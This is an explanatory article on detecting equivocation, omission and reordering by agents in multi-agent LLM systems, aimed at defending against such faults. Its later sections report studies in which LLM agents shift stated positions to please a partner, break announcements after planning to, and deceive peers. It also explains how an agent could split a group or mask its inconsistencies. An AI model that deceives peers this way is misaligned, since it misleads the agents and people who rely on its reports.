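# Detecting equivocation by agents in multi-agent LLM systems

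## How agents exchange messages and who sees what

A multi-agent LLM system is a group of software agents that work on a common task by sending one another messages. A large language model (LLM) chooses what each agent writes and does. *Beyond tokens* (2026) describes the usual formal setup, which has N agents, each with instructions for its role, possibly some tools, and a communication channel. At each step, one agent sends a message to one or more peers, and an explicit or implicit controller decides who speaks next.

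An agent that sends a message to several peers can often send them different versions. It *equivocates* when those versions are incompatible and the peers should all have received the same message. Computer scientists have studied this fault in networks of ordinary computers since around 1980. LLM agents exchange mostly free text, and they may equivocate carelessly or deliberately.

### What one agent can see

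A language model answers from its context, which is the text that the surrounding software gives it for each call, such as instructions, earlier messages, tool results and saved notes. Training gives the model general knowledge but no record of the messages agents exchange during a task, so an agent has no trace of a message that never reaches it. An agent's *view* is everything it has received and sent, in the order it saw it. An agent can judge its peers only by its view, and in a long task its context may hold only part of that view.

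The original SOTOPIA research simulator staged conversations between two agents and gave both the same observation at every turn. YS, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOTOPIA-TOM* that this design leaks private messages as soon as a third agent joins. They added an optional "to" field that limits a message to the agents listed; if the speaker leaves it empty, everyone receives the message. The environment builds a separate observation for each agent on every turn, so a scenario with five agents can produce five different records of one conversation. A separate model scores the run afterwards from a complete record, in which every utterance is numbered and marked as public or private. None of the participants sees this record.

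Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, must choose a supplier, and only A has access to the supplier checks. A tells B and C "supplier X passed the check" and tells D "supplier X failed the check". B's and C's views contain the first message, D's view contains the second, and only A's view contains both. *MESA* (2026), a study of which communication channels matter most for security, observes that a system's design determines what information each agent has and whether it can verify an incoming message for itself. In this example, B, C and D cannot verify A's messages, so they rely on A.

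### Who holds a record of everything

Whether A can split the group like this depends largely on the route its messages take.

In the most centralized arrangement, an *orchestrator* (one agent or program in the middle) hands out the work, collects the results and passes them on. Its log is complete. Agent A reports once, the orchestrator relays the report to B, C and D, and A has no separate channel to D for sending a different version. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) write in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* that such a center can enforce rules on messages in transit, that a trusted party can validate intermediate results, and that the log supports later checks. But everyone must trust the center. If the orchestrator relayed "passed" to B and "failed" to D, they would see the same messages as if A had equivocated, and A would probably get the blame.

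A *shared board*, also known as a blackboard or group chat, keeps the common record but has no central planner. In the design that *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes, each agent appends a summary to a group chat when it finishes its part, and the next agent receives the whole history, unfiltered. A would write one line about supplier X, and the other three would read that line. Two things can still go wrong. First, a system may run several boards at once. In *Terrarium* (2025), a framework for studying the security of such groups, a "factor graph" works like a configuration file and determines which agents belong to which board. If B and C share one board with A, and D shares another, A can post a different result on each. Second, somebody runs the board's software, and an agent can't tell from its own copy whether the others received the same one. For this reason, Laws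 and colleagues count the board as a central component, and they note that *Terrarium* found it open to several classes of attack.

The third arrangement uses *direct messages between independently run agents*, each with its own operator, model and memory. Nobody holds a complete record. Laws and colleagues study a version in which each agent does the part of a task it can handle, then picks a successor for the rest. It sends the successor the user's original task, all the work completed so far, and the work that remains. The successor therefore receives the history as the last sender chose to write it. In one attack they describe, an agent changes, drops or inserts entries in the list of completed work. In their experiments, the most effective attacks by a single malicious agent made every task fail.

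A hop-by-hop message has one recipient at a time, so the supplier decision fits better with another decentralized pattern that Laws and colleagues describe, in which agents negotiate, bid or debate until they agree on a plan. Laws and colleagues regard these systems as resistant to malicious agents because no single agent controls how the group divides up the task. That seems right about control of the plan, but A can still tell B and D different things if the negotiation runs over private messages.

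Many real systems mix the arrangements. Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CalBench*, built a scheduling game with both public and private channels. In their main experiments, each of five agents manages one person's calendar, which the other agents cannot see. Every new meeting has three participants, who must all write it into the same one of 16 time slots. The game offers three kinds of channel for working this out:

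- a direct message to one other agent,
- a group chat for the participants in the meeting,
- a group chat for all the agents.

Each participant then submits its calendar changes independently, and the environment checks whether they match. A proposal in the participants' chat reaches everyone, but by direct message an agent can propose slot 4 to one colleague and slot 9 to the other, and neither will notice until the meeting falls through. The environment then only marks the meeting as unresolved and moves on to the next one, so the participants learn that something went wrong but not which message caused it. Failures are also common without any deceit. Zou and colleagues made the game cooperative, yet the seven models they tested scheduled only about 77% to 93% of their meetings, depending on the model and the penalty for moving existing appointments. An agent that sees coordination fail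 therefore has little reason to suspect equivocation in particular.

*MESA* notes that a system's configuration specifies which agents may exchange messages before anything runs. An operator can therefore check in advance which agents have separate channels to two peers and so could equivocate. The configuration does not show which of the possible messages the agents will send, or which messages will affect the result.

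### What the A2A protocol guarantees

Agents from different companies need a common format to exchange anything. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that provides one. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), Google published the protocol in April 2025, version 1.0 froze on March 12, 2026, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on August 17, with support from more than 150 organizations. A small revision, version 1.0.1, came out in May 2026.

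The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* standardizes how one agent, the client, delegates a task to another, the server. The client sees the task's identifier, states and results, but not the server's memory or tools. The core operations do not include sending a message to a group. To inform B, C and D, A makes three requests, and any resulting tasks have different identifiers because each server generates its own. A message contains an identifier that its sender generates, a role (client or server), the content, and optional fields for context and metadata. It has no standard fields for a signature or a list of recipients, so B cannot tell from its message that C and D were meant to receive the same one.

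The protocol does contain a consistency rule for traffic in the other direction. When several clients subscribe to the same task on a server, the specification requires the server to send every event to all open streams in the same order. If B, C and D all subscribed to a supplier-checking task that A runs, and A followed the rule, all three would read the same result. But the rule relies on A to follow it and gives subscribers no way to compare what they received, so it protects more against poorly written software than against a dishonest agent.

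Messages can also be lost when every agent behaves correctly. A client that loses its connection and reconnects may miss status messages, and the agent running the task decides which messages to keep in the task's history. The specification forbids treating messages as a reliable way to deliver critical information. Results should be sent as *artifacts*, the protocol's name for the outputs of a task. A server sends push notifications to an address the client has registered. It must try at least once and may give up after repeated failures. So if D never hears about supplier X, the cause may be A's choice or a network fault.

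Other protocols do not fill the gap. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, surveyed 18 of them and found increasingly mature support for transport and message formats, but little for verifying that agents understand a message in the same way. They define reliability as a guarantee that a single stream delivers what the sender puts in, in order, so A can still send conflicting accounts over three reliable streams. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, compared A2A 1.0.1 with four other standards and found that A2A has no log that shows tampering and allows people to reconstruct a decision. Traceability, one of A2A's official example extensions, adds identifiers for following a request through a system but does not protect the record. Developers could use A2A's extension mechanism to add group membership, voting or a protected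 log, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had yet proposed such an extension.

Under these rules, D's software receives a request over an encrypted connection, with credentials that identify A. The message has an identifier, a role and one piece of text, "supplier X failed the check". The format is valid, and the sender is the agent whose job is to report on checks. The content is unremarkable, since suppliers do fail checks. B and C receive "supplier X passed the check" in the same way and find nothing wrong either. When the group decides, B and C favor X and D opposes it, which looks like an ordinary difference of opinion.

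### Assumptions about agents and delays

Any method for catching A must assume something about how agents may misbehave. An *honest* agent follows the communication protocol, whether or not its answers are right. If A misreads the check and tells all three peers "passed" when X failed, A is wrong but honest in this sense. A *Byzantine* agent may depart from the protocol in any way, through malice, compromise or fault. The name comes from a 1982 puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. By convention, n is the total number of agents and f is the number that are Byzantine, so the supplier example has n = 4 and f = 1.

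Laws and colleagues, for example, consider a malicious LLM agent that may be hostile from the day it joins, or may be a normal agent that an attacker has taken over through prompt injection, that is, by planting instructions in text the agent reads. It can send anything to anyone, ignore a task or stall indefinitely, but it cannot forge messages from other agents or see the messages they send each other. Laws and colleagues also make the simplifying assumption that malicious agents do not work together, whereas the general Byzantine model allows any amount of collusion. The general model also covers accidents. If the protocol requires A to send all three peers the same result and the LLM behind A garbles the copy for D, A counts as Byzantine even though nobody intended any harm.

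The other assumption concerns *message delay*. Delay is bounded if every message between honest agents arrives within a known time limit, and unbounded if messages arrive eventually but with no known limit. If the limit is one minute, D can conclude after a minute that a message it was expecting is not coming. Without a known limit, D cannot tell a message that A never sent from a slow one. A short limit is risky with LLM agents because honest ones can be very slow. A2A allows long-running tasks, and by default a client's request waits until the task ends or needs further input.

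### Hashes and digital signatures

Most of the technical remedies rest on two tools from cryptography. The first is the *hash*, a short fingerprint of a text, designed so that finding two texts with the same fingerprint is infeasible. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any text into 64 hexadecimal characters. If B, C and D each hashed what A told them and compared the results, B's and C's would match and D's would differ. Only identical texts match, because even one extra space changes the whole hash. Agents can also link messages into a *hash chain* by including in each message the hash of the one before, which makes later changes detectable.

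A *digital signature* is a code that only the holder of a secret key can attach to a message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If A signs a message to D, D can later show it to B as evidence that it came from A. An encrypted connection with a login assures D that it is talking to A, but leaves D with no such evidence to show B.

A2A already uses both tools for the Agent Card, a file that an agent publishes to describe its skills and give its address. The agent may sign this card. Before it is signed, the software puts the card into a standard form, with fixed rules for spacing and entry order, so that the same card always gives the same hash, according to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation. A reader then checks the signature with the agent's public key. The signature protects A's description of itself but not A's messages.

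If A also signed its messages, B would hold a signed "passed" and D a signed "failed", both with valid signatures. A signature ties a text to a key, but doesn't show whether the text is true or what other recipients got. D would still have no reason to doubt its copy until it saw B's.

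## What counts as equivocation, omission and reordering

Even if D saw B's copy, a difference between the two texts would not by itself show that A did anything wrong. Agents routinely send different things to different peers, such as a contract to one and a price list to another. A definition of equivocation has to distinguish this from A's conflicting messages about supplier X.

*Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) used "equivocation" for a faulty machine's ability to say different things to different parties. *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) credited that paper with coining the term and defined it more narrowly. Under this definition, a process equivocates if it sends different messages to different recipients in the same round when the protocol required it to send them all the same message. *On Conflict-Free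 Replicated Data Types and Equivocation in Byzantine Environments* (Jacob, Bayreuther and Hartenstein, 2021) adds that each version looks valid on its own, so a recipient needs both to see the conflict.

For LLM agents, this comes to four conditions. An agent equivocates when

- the messages come from one sender,
- they claim the same *slot*, the identifier that makes them versions of one message,
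- their contents are incompatible, and
- they reach at least two honest recipients who were due the same content.

If A tells B and C that the check passed but tells D that it failed, A's messages meet all four conditions, provided the group's rules require A to report the same result to all three peers.

### Sender, slot, contents and recipients

The sender is the identity that peers hold responsible for a message, in practice a login or a key. If two separate agents check supplier X and reach opposite verdicts, they disagree, but neither has equivocated. If an orchestrator changes A's "passed" to "failed" before relaying it to D, the orchestrator is at fault.

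Equivocation does not have to be intentional. Under Algorand's *Broadcast Rules*, the nodes that run this blockchain must not cast certain votes twice with the same round, period and step but for different values. The rules also recommend that a node save its state before it votes, because otherwise it could accidentally vote again for a different value after a power failure. An LLM agent can make the same mistake if it loses its notes and answers the same request again, but differently.

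The slot determines which messages the peers should compare. Clement and colleagues express it as a number k. In a system that rules out equivocation, if (k, m) and (k, m′) from one process are both valid, then the messages m and m′ are the same. In the hop-by-hop system of Laws and colleagues, where each agent does part of a task and passes on the rest, the slot is the task's identifier together with the step number. An honest agent accepts each combination of identifier and step number only once, so it signs at most one message for it.

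A slot can be too wide or too narrow. If it covers everything A writes about supplier X, an honest update looks like a conflict with the earlier report. If the slot is just a fresh identifier that the sender gives each message, A can send "passed" and "failed" under different identifiers without reusing a slot. A2A's sender-generated identifiers allow this, so a group that wants to catch equivocation over A2A has to put a shared slot, such as "supplier task, step 3", in the message text or metadata.

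Under the formula of Clement and colleagues, any difference between two contents makes them incompatible. That suits machines that vote for fixed values, but LLM agents rarely word a message the same way twice. An agent that tells B "Supplier X passed" and tells D "the check on X found no problems" has told them the same thing. A workable test for free text is that two contents are incompatible if they cannot both be true, or if a peer relying on one would decide the matter at hand differently from a peer relying on the other. Applying that test to paraphrases takes judgment.

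Finally, equivocation requires two honest recipients. If A tells B "passed" and later, for the same slot, "failed", B holds both messages and can see the contradiction without help. Backes, Bendun and colleagues (2013), in *Asynchronous MPC with a Strict Honest Majority Using Non-equivocation*, describe the behavior they want to prevent as conflicting statements to "different (honest) parties". The recipients must be honest because a Byzantine recipient may be A's accomplice, and A does not mislead anyone by sending an accomplice a conflicting message in private.

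Laws and colleagues likewise note that a version of a task cannot affect the result if it never reaches an honest agent or the user. But their auditor treats two signed messages for one slot as showing malice, whoever received them, because an honest agent would never sign both. A system can therefore have evidence against A before A has misled anyone.

### Why the sender must owe everyone the same content

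Some shorter definitions leave out the duty to send every recipient the same thing. *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* (Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen, 2012) describes equivocating as saying different things to different processors. This causes few problems in Byzantine agreement, where a processor must normally send all the others the same value. Applied to LLM agents, it would count honest behavior as equivocation, such as when an orchestrator gives B the contract and C the price list in the same step of the same task.

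When Laws and colleagues extended their protocol from a single chain of agents to tasks with parallel parts, they had to allow for an agent sending two subtasks to two successors. A step number then no longer identifies a single message, so each message instead lists the earlier messages it builds on.

Some cryptographic protocols require different parties to receive different messages. Applebaum and Pinkas study distributed key generation, in which a group creates a secret key that no member knows. Each party should end up with a different private share of the key, but all parties should get the same public value, which is computed from the key. Someone who compared the parties' messages without knowing the protocol's rules could not tell which differences violated them.

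A detector that ignored the duty would raise an alarm at every routine delegation, and operators would soon stop reading the alarms. Agents could avoid suspicion only by sending everything, including private data, to everyone. An agent that offered two sellers different prices would count as equivocating even where market rules allowed it.

Under this condition, an agent in a loosely specified system could tell each peer whatever suits it and never meet the definition of equivocation, because hardly any message there is officially common. The agent may well be lying, but its peers could not prove equivocation by comparing copies. Even in familiar systems, it can be unclear whether everyone must receive the same message. Gegenhuber, Grefner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Send and Pretend*, a study of group chats in messenger apps, that features such as polls lead members to expect a common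 view of the conversation. Signal, one of the apps, replied that providing a common view is not currently an explicit security goal.

Designers of agent systems can mark in advance which messages are common and list their recipients, so that B knows C and D should have received the same text. A sender can also commit to sending the same text by writing "I am telling all three of you the same thing".

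### Hard cases

Suppose A knows that supplier X failed the check but tells B, C and D that it passed. All three receive the same text, so A has lied but not equivocated. *PCM* (2026), which proposes messages that carry evidence for their claims, says that an agent that signs with its own key "signs its own lie". Chun and colleagues' trusted log has the same limit as a signature. It makes a machine give everyone the same answer, even when that answer is wrong.

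Equivocation and uniform lies call for different remedies. B, C and D can expose equivocation by comparing their copies of the message. If the lie is uniform, their copies will match, and they have to look into supplier X instead. Equivocation also reduces the number of faulty members a group can tolerate when it has to reach agreement. Jaffe and colleagues recall the classical result that agreement among n processors, f of them faulty, is impossible unless n > 3f, because faulty processors can equivocate. If a broadcast channel forces every processor to tell all the others the same thing, n > 2f is enough, so a group of seven can tolerate three faulty members instead of two.

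Some work on LLM agents defines the same terms differently. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, call an agent Byzantine even if it follows the protocol and only gets the answer wrong. They put "sending inconsistent information to different neighbors" in a separate, adversarial class. Agents that are only faulty do not equivocate, because they follow the protocol.

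A summary shortened for one peer is harder to judge. Suppose the check produced a ten-page report that includes the supplier's bank records, which D has no clearance to see. A sends the full report to B and C, and sends D a single line, "supplier X passed". A has not equivocated, because D had no right to the bank records and the line it received agrees with the report. But if the report's verdict is "passed, provided that X renews its insurance by March", A has equivocated. The condition is part of the verdict, which A owed to everyone, and without it D may approve an order that B and C would hold back.

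Signatures complicate this case. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) proposes that an orchestrator sign a list of a task's requirements, and warns that such signed lists "cannot be summarized". A signature on the full text is not valid for a shortened version, so A has to sign D's version separately. If both versions carry the same slot, A would count as malicious under the rule of Laws and colleagues, even though it was protecting the bank records. A can avoid this by sending the verdict to everyone in one slot and the bank records to B and C in another.

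An honest correction can look like equivocation if it reaches peers at different times. Suppose A sends "passed" to all three peers, discovers a mistake and sends "correction: supplier X failed". B and C receive the correction within a minute, but D receives it after twenty. Until then, D's information contradicts theirs, as it would if A had equivocated. A has not equivocated, because the correction is a new message with its own slot, and A sent both messages to all three peers, as it was required to.

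If A reuses the original slot for the corrected text, an honest correction can permanently split the group. Gegenhuber and colleagues found that WhatsApp and Signal clients silently ignore a second group message with an identifier they already hold. Agents built the same way would keep "passed" if they had already received it and accept "failed" if they had not.

Breaking a promise made to the whole group is not equivocation, because every peer received the same message. For example, A might tell the group that it will ask supplier X for references and never do so, or an agent in a scheduling game such as CalBench might agree in the participants' chat to meet at ten and then enter noon in its calendar. To detect this, peers have to compare the message with the action. Even if the action is itself a message, it occupies a different slot from the promise. An agent that announces "I will vote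 for X" and then sends everyone a vote for Y has changed its mind or misled the group. It would equivocate if it sent B a vote for X and C a vote for Y.

Lastly, an agent that says one thing in private and another in public is not necessarily equivocating. For example, A might tell B in a direct message that supplier X looks risky, then recommend X in the group chat. B has both messages, so it can notice the discrepancy without help and has good reason to distrust A. But the other agents were not entitled to the private remark, and the two messages belong to different slots. A definition that covered this case would also forbid agents to sound out a colleague before taking a position. If the rules require one assessment from each agent, however, and A sends "risky" to B and "safe" to C, A is equivocating even though the messages are private, because both peers were due the same assessment.

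### Equivocation as vague speech

In everyday English, to equivocate is to speak vaguely to avoid committing to anything. Some deception researchers use the word this way, so their results are easy to misread as evidence about conflicting messages.

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026), agents running Llama 3.2 played 1,100 games of *Among Us* in groups of four to eight. Most players are crewmates, who complete tasks, and the rest are secret impostors, who try to eliminate them. When someone reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the surviving players discuss what happened and vote on whom to eject. Another model, Gemini, labeled 91.2% of the deceptive statements in these discussions as equivocation, 2.2% as falsification and 0.7% as concealment, and could not classify the rest. One example of equivocation is "I was near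 Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened."

The 91.2% therefore measures how often deceptive statements were vague. All the survivors share one discussion, so when an impostor claims to have been near Storage, they all receive the same version of the claim. Because the game's meetings have no private channels, the discussions could not show how often models send conflicting versions of a message, however many games the researchers ran. The study also uses "concealment" in a special sense, to mean leaving a fact out of a statement that everyone hears, whereas omission means keeping a whole message from some peers.

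The finding may still matter for detection, because an agent that prefers vague wording to plain falsehood could give B and D accounts that suggest opposite conclusions without directly contradicting each other.

Other work describes equivocation without using the word. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) presents a design in which some agents write answers and others score them. It lists "fork attacks" among the things a Byzantine agent may do, and explains them as sending different values to different agents.

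### Omission

Jacob and colleagues define omission as sending an update to only some of the recipients the protocol intends. If A tells B and C "passed" and sends D nothing, A commits omission. No two messages conflict, and D may not know the message existed. If A sends the result to nobody, it fails at its job, but its peers' views still agree, since all three lack the same message.

Omission can do serious harm even where lying is impossible. Madsen's doctoral thesis on business processes that several companies run together describes a system in which protected hardware runs every participant's protocol code, and peers discard any message the code did not produce. This prevents a dishonest participant from sending false messages, but Madsen points out that the participant can still break consistency through omissions.

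Omission becomes equivocation when the sender makes conflicting claims to different agents. If A tells B "passed" and then answers D's question with "no result yet", A has equivocated, whereas not answering D would only be omission.

The same happens with shared histories. Chun and colleagues describe a server that keeps a log of requests from two clients, a and b. The log contains one request from each client, then a second from a. When b asks for the log, the server returns only the first two entries. Client b then appends its own request, so the clients hold histories that agree on the first two entries and differ on the third. The server withheld an entry, but it also presented the shortened log as complete, and that log conflicts with a's. An agent in a hop-by-hop chain does the same thing if it drops an entry from the list of completed work and another honest peer receives the full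 list.

Jacob and colleagues show that some equivocation can be treated as omission. They study shared data structures whose copies give the same result when merged in any order, such as a set of candidate suppliers to which agents may only add names. Suppose A should send B and D the same update but sends "add X" to B and "add Y" to D. The peers can treat these as two separate updates, each of which A failed to send to one of them. Once the honest peers pass on the updates they received, everyone has both names.

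Passing conflicting messages on to every agent works only when any two valid updates can both be accepted. "Passed" and "failed" cannot both be the verdict on one check, so once every agent had both messages, the group would still have to decide which one counts.

### Reordering and the four grades of transcript consistency

An agent can also mislead its peers even when every message reaches everyone unaltered. It commits *reordering* when it causes honest peers to see the same messages in different orders when they should all see the same order. In an example from Chun and colleagues, two clients write to the same variable at about the same time. A faulty server can show one client that the first write prevailed and the other that the second did.

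Any agent that relays messages can reorder them, and so can a sender that delays one peer's copy. Network delays can also reorder messages when no agent intends it. Numbering the messages limits the opportunities for reordering. If A labels one proposal "1" for B and "2" for C, and another "2" for B and "1" for C, it has equivocated, because it sent B and C different contents under the same number.

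How much reordering matters depends on how closely the peers' views have to agree. Gegenhuber and colleagues distinguish four grades of *transcript consistency*. A participant's transcript consists of the messages it accepts as part of the conversation, and each grade sets a condition that must hold between any two honest participants:

- *Set consistency*: their transcripts contain the same messages, in whatever order.
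- *Participant consistency*: they contain the same messages, and those from any one sender appear in the same order.
- *Causal consistency*: they contain the same messages, and a message always comes after those it depends on. If an agent received one message before sending another, the later one depends on the earlier.
- *Total consistency*: they contain the same messages in the same order throughout.

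The grades run from weakest to strongest under the usual convention that an agent's later messages also count as depending on its own earlier ones. All four require only that the transcripts agree eventually, because messages take time to arrive and participants go offline, so D's twenty-minute wait for the correction violates none of them.

The table gives the effect of each kind of misconduct if the peers never repair the damage.

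| Misconduct | Set | Participant | Causal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| Omission toward some peers | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| Reordering one sender's messages | holds | broken | broken | broken |
| Putting a reply before another agent's message that it answers | holds | holds | broken | broken |
| Reordering independent messages from different senders | holds | holds | holds | broken |
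| Telling everyone the same lie | holds | holds | holds | holds |

Agents can sometimes restore set consistency after an equivocation. For example, B and D can forward their copies until everyone holds both "passed" and "failed", although A has still equivocated.

Reordering independent messages can change a decision. Suppose a fifth agent, E, controls the budget, and the group reads "approved" as a reply to the latest proposal. A wants supplier X, so it sends its proposal to B, D and E at once but holds back C's copy. D, which has not yet seen A's message, proposes supplier Y, and A then releases C's copy. E receives X and then Y, prefers Y, and writes "approved" to everyone. C has received Y and then X, so it concludes that E approved X.

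B sees the proposal for X, the proposal for Y and then the approval, so it orders from Y. C sees Y, X and then the approval, so it orders from X. Both hold three identical messages, so set consistency holds. Participant consistency holds because each sender wrote only one message. Causal consistency holds because the approval follows both proposals in both views and neither proposal depends on the other. Only total consistency would prevent B and C from seeing the proposals in different sequences. If B and C compare the hashes of the messages one by one, every hash matches, and A can blame a slow connection for the delay.

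Total consistency is a stronger requirement than one ambiguous word justifies. E could write "approved: supplier Y" instead, and the order would no longer matter. "I approve the second proposal" would be as ambiguous as "approved", since B and C count the proposals differently. Gegenhuber and colleagues exploited a similar weakness in messenger polls that record a vote by the option's position in the list. After they swapped the options for one member, a vote for "retreat" counted as "attack". E could also identify D's proposal by its hash, which would also prove that the proposal came before the approval, as Jacob and colleagues note.

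## Evidence that agents give peers different accounts

Agent A can tell B "passed" and D "failed" only if the channel allows it, and will do so only if something leads it to. Researchers have shown that group chats used by billions of people allow such conflicting messages. The evidence that agents send them is less direct. Many experiments have caught LLM agents saying one thing while planning or doing another, but no published study appears to have counted how often an agent gives two peers incompatible versions of one message.

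### Group chats that show members different messages

Gegenhuber and colleagues tested WhatsApp, Signal, iMessage and Threema, which have between about 12 million and 3.5 billion users each. They assumed the attacker is an ordinary group member who runs altered software but cannot break the encryption, control the company's server or get into anyone else's phone. The researchers attacked only their own accounts, and the victims' devices ran the normal apps.

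In all four messengers, the attacker could show people different texts for what looked like one message, withhold it from some of them, or change the order of messages. The apps therefore fail to meet even set consistency, the weakest of the four grades. In one demonstration, Alice sees the original details of a meeting, Bob sees a different time, room and building, and Carol sees nothing. In every app except Threema, the attacker could also show one person different messages on a phone and a laptop.

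The weakness arises in iMessage and Threema because they encrypt a group message separately for each member, and nothing ensures that the copies match. Likewise, nothing ensures that an agent gives B, C and D the same information when it sends three separate A2A requests. WhatsApp and Signal normally broadcast one encrypted message to the whole group, which should prevent members from receiving different versions. But both also accept individual copies as a fallback for members who could not decrypt the broadcast, so a sender can still send different versions to different members.

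The servers do not detect the attack, and the apps show victims an altered message like any other. WhatsApp can briefly show an error when a message fails to decrypt, but the sender can suppress it. The sender can also set messages to delete automatically, which removes the evidence.

Replies and emoji reactions to the true version can also make a false version look credible, because the apps attach them to a message's identifier, whatever text each member received. In one demonstration, group members reacted warmly to a harmless link, and their reactions also appeared under the malicious link that a single victim had received. Agents would have the same problem if their approvals identified a message only by its slot. If E writes "I approve step 3", each peer will take that as support for the version of step 3 it received.

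Equivocation can do more harm in polls because an app presents the outcome as settled. The creator of a poll could swap the options for one member, or ask some members the opposite question, so that a yes to one proposal counted as a yes to its reverse. WhatsApp identifies a vote by the hash of the chosen option, which guards against swapped options, but the hash does not cover the question. In Threema, the creator sends out the final tally and could rewrite it, and a dishonest voter could add hidden votes to their own. Voters could also send different votes to different members, who then saw different interim results.

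Gegenhuber and colleagues notified the companies in February 2026. By late July, Meta had paid a $1,000 bounty and planned to protect the poll question in WhatsApp, and Threema planned to stop voters from inflating their votes. No company had announced a change that would give all members the same view, although Signal said its redesign of group chats might bring that closer.

These experiments show what a member can do, but not how often anyone does it. The companies probably don't know either, because the apps leave so little trace.

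### Statements in public and off the record

Equivocation requires an agent to change its account to suit the audience. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models do this when nobody asks them to. Two agents running the same model spend five rounds discussing a decision with two options, such as whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. On each turn, an agent first answers off the record, after a prompt that promises confidentiality, and then speaks publicly to its partner. It starts both answers by naming one of the two options, so the researchers can compare its private and public positions directly. The prompts never tell the agents to agree, persuade or win.

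In some runs, the prompt also gave one agent a reason to please the other, such as a debt to a sponsor or a grant it hoped to get. That agent's public and off-record positions then differed on 39.9% of its turns, compared with 2.8% when it had no such reason. Extra background that supported the agent's own role had no such effect (0.5%), so a longer prompt does not explain the rise. The partner, which had no reason to please anyone, had differing positions on less than 1% of its turns in both cases.

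The whole experiment, including the runs without such a reason, had 750 runs with ten models, and the results varied widely between models. Each figure in the table is the share of 75 turns on which the targeted agent's two positions differed.

| Model | No added reason | Reason from the past | Reason in the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 0.0% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
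| GLM-5 | 5.4% | 82.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.0% | 37.3% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12.0% | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 5.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.4% | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

Some agents gave their reasons in private. One wrote that it had sided with the committee in public to defer to its sponsor's influence, but that it still found the evidence for the promotion insufficient.

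Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues also removed the named options from the answers and had a classifier compare the remaining text in each pair. The rate of outright contradictions rose from 2.1% to 19.4%, about half as much as the rate of pairs naming different options. Many agents that switched sides evidently worded their reasons so that the two texts were compatible. A peer that looked only for contradictory sentences would miss those cases.

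Of the studies of LLM agents described here, this study comes closest to equivocation in form. The same agent answers the same question twice at the same point in the conversation, and changes its answer depending on who will see it. But no peer receives the off-record answer, so no two peers hold conflicting versions. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues also warn against treating the off-record answer as the model's real belief, since it is only a second output under a different prompt.

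An agent that shifts its position to please one partner might well shift it in opposite directions for two partners who want different things. That would be equivocation if the agent was supposed to give both the same assessment. The experiment could not show this because each run had only one partner.

In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), ten agents discuss a factual question in a shared chatroom for 16 rounds, while up to three of them push a false claim. The researchers question the agents in private to see whether their answers match what they tell the group. All ten read the same chat, so an agent can't tell one peer something different from what it tells another. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) gives each of five agents a public voice, a private monologue and a "whisper" that reaches only chosen peers. Whispers would let an agent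 give peers different accounts, but the study compares public speech with private monologue.

### Announcements, plans and silence

If an agent's words and actions differ, it may have planned to mislead its peers or simply changed its mind. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two by having agents state their plans first. The study used six games, each played by five agents over ten rounds. In each round, every agent privately stated what it intended to do and what it would announce, made its announcement to the whole group, and then acted. In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, the group splits a restaurant bill evenly and each agent orders a cheap or an expensive meal. GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played about 126,000 agent-rounds in all.

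In groups where every agent ran the same model, the share of broken announcements ranged from 0% to 98.6%. Claude kept every announcement in a game where payoffs depend on the group's lowest effort, but broke 61.9% in a volunteering game, where one player must take a loss for everyone. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% in the Diner's Dilemma. In the games where GPT-5.2 and Llama broke announcements most often, the agent's private plan already differed from its announcement in over 90% of the broken cases. In the volunteering game, however, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements were planned.

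A broken announcement can be harmless. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents mostly announced an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one. They earned 2.99 points each, while GPT-5.2's agents, who all ordered expensive meals, earned 2.00. Behavior also changed with experience, as Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the same game but only 6% in the second.

In this design all the peers hear the same announcement, so a false one is a broken promise or the same lie told to everyone, rather than equivocation. The study does add evidence about intent, since models will write down a plan to announce one thing and do another, and then carry it out. Shi and colleagues caution that the plan is itself generated text and may not reflect what drives the action. Asking an agent to state its intended action and its announcement separately might also suggest to it that the two can differ.

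To find out how much the test shaped the result, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, put GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation where they gather resources and write to each other freely. The prompts mentioned neither deception nor strategy. Agents with fully aligned goals still deceived in 28.65% of their messages, more than competing agents (21.65%) or mixed groups (19.31%). Among aligned agents, rounds of impulsive deception outnumbered premeditated ones by about four to one. Among competing agents, premeditated rounds were more common.

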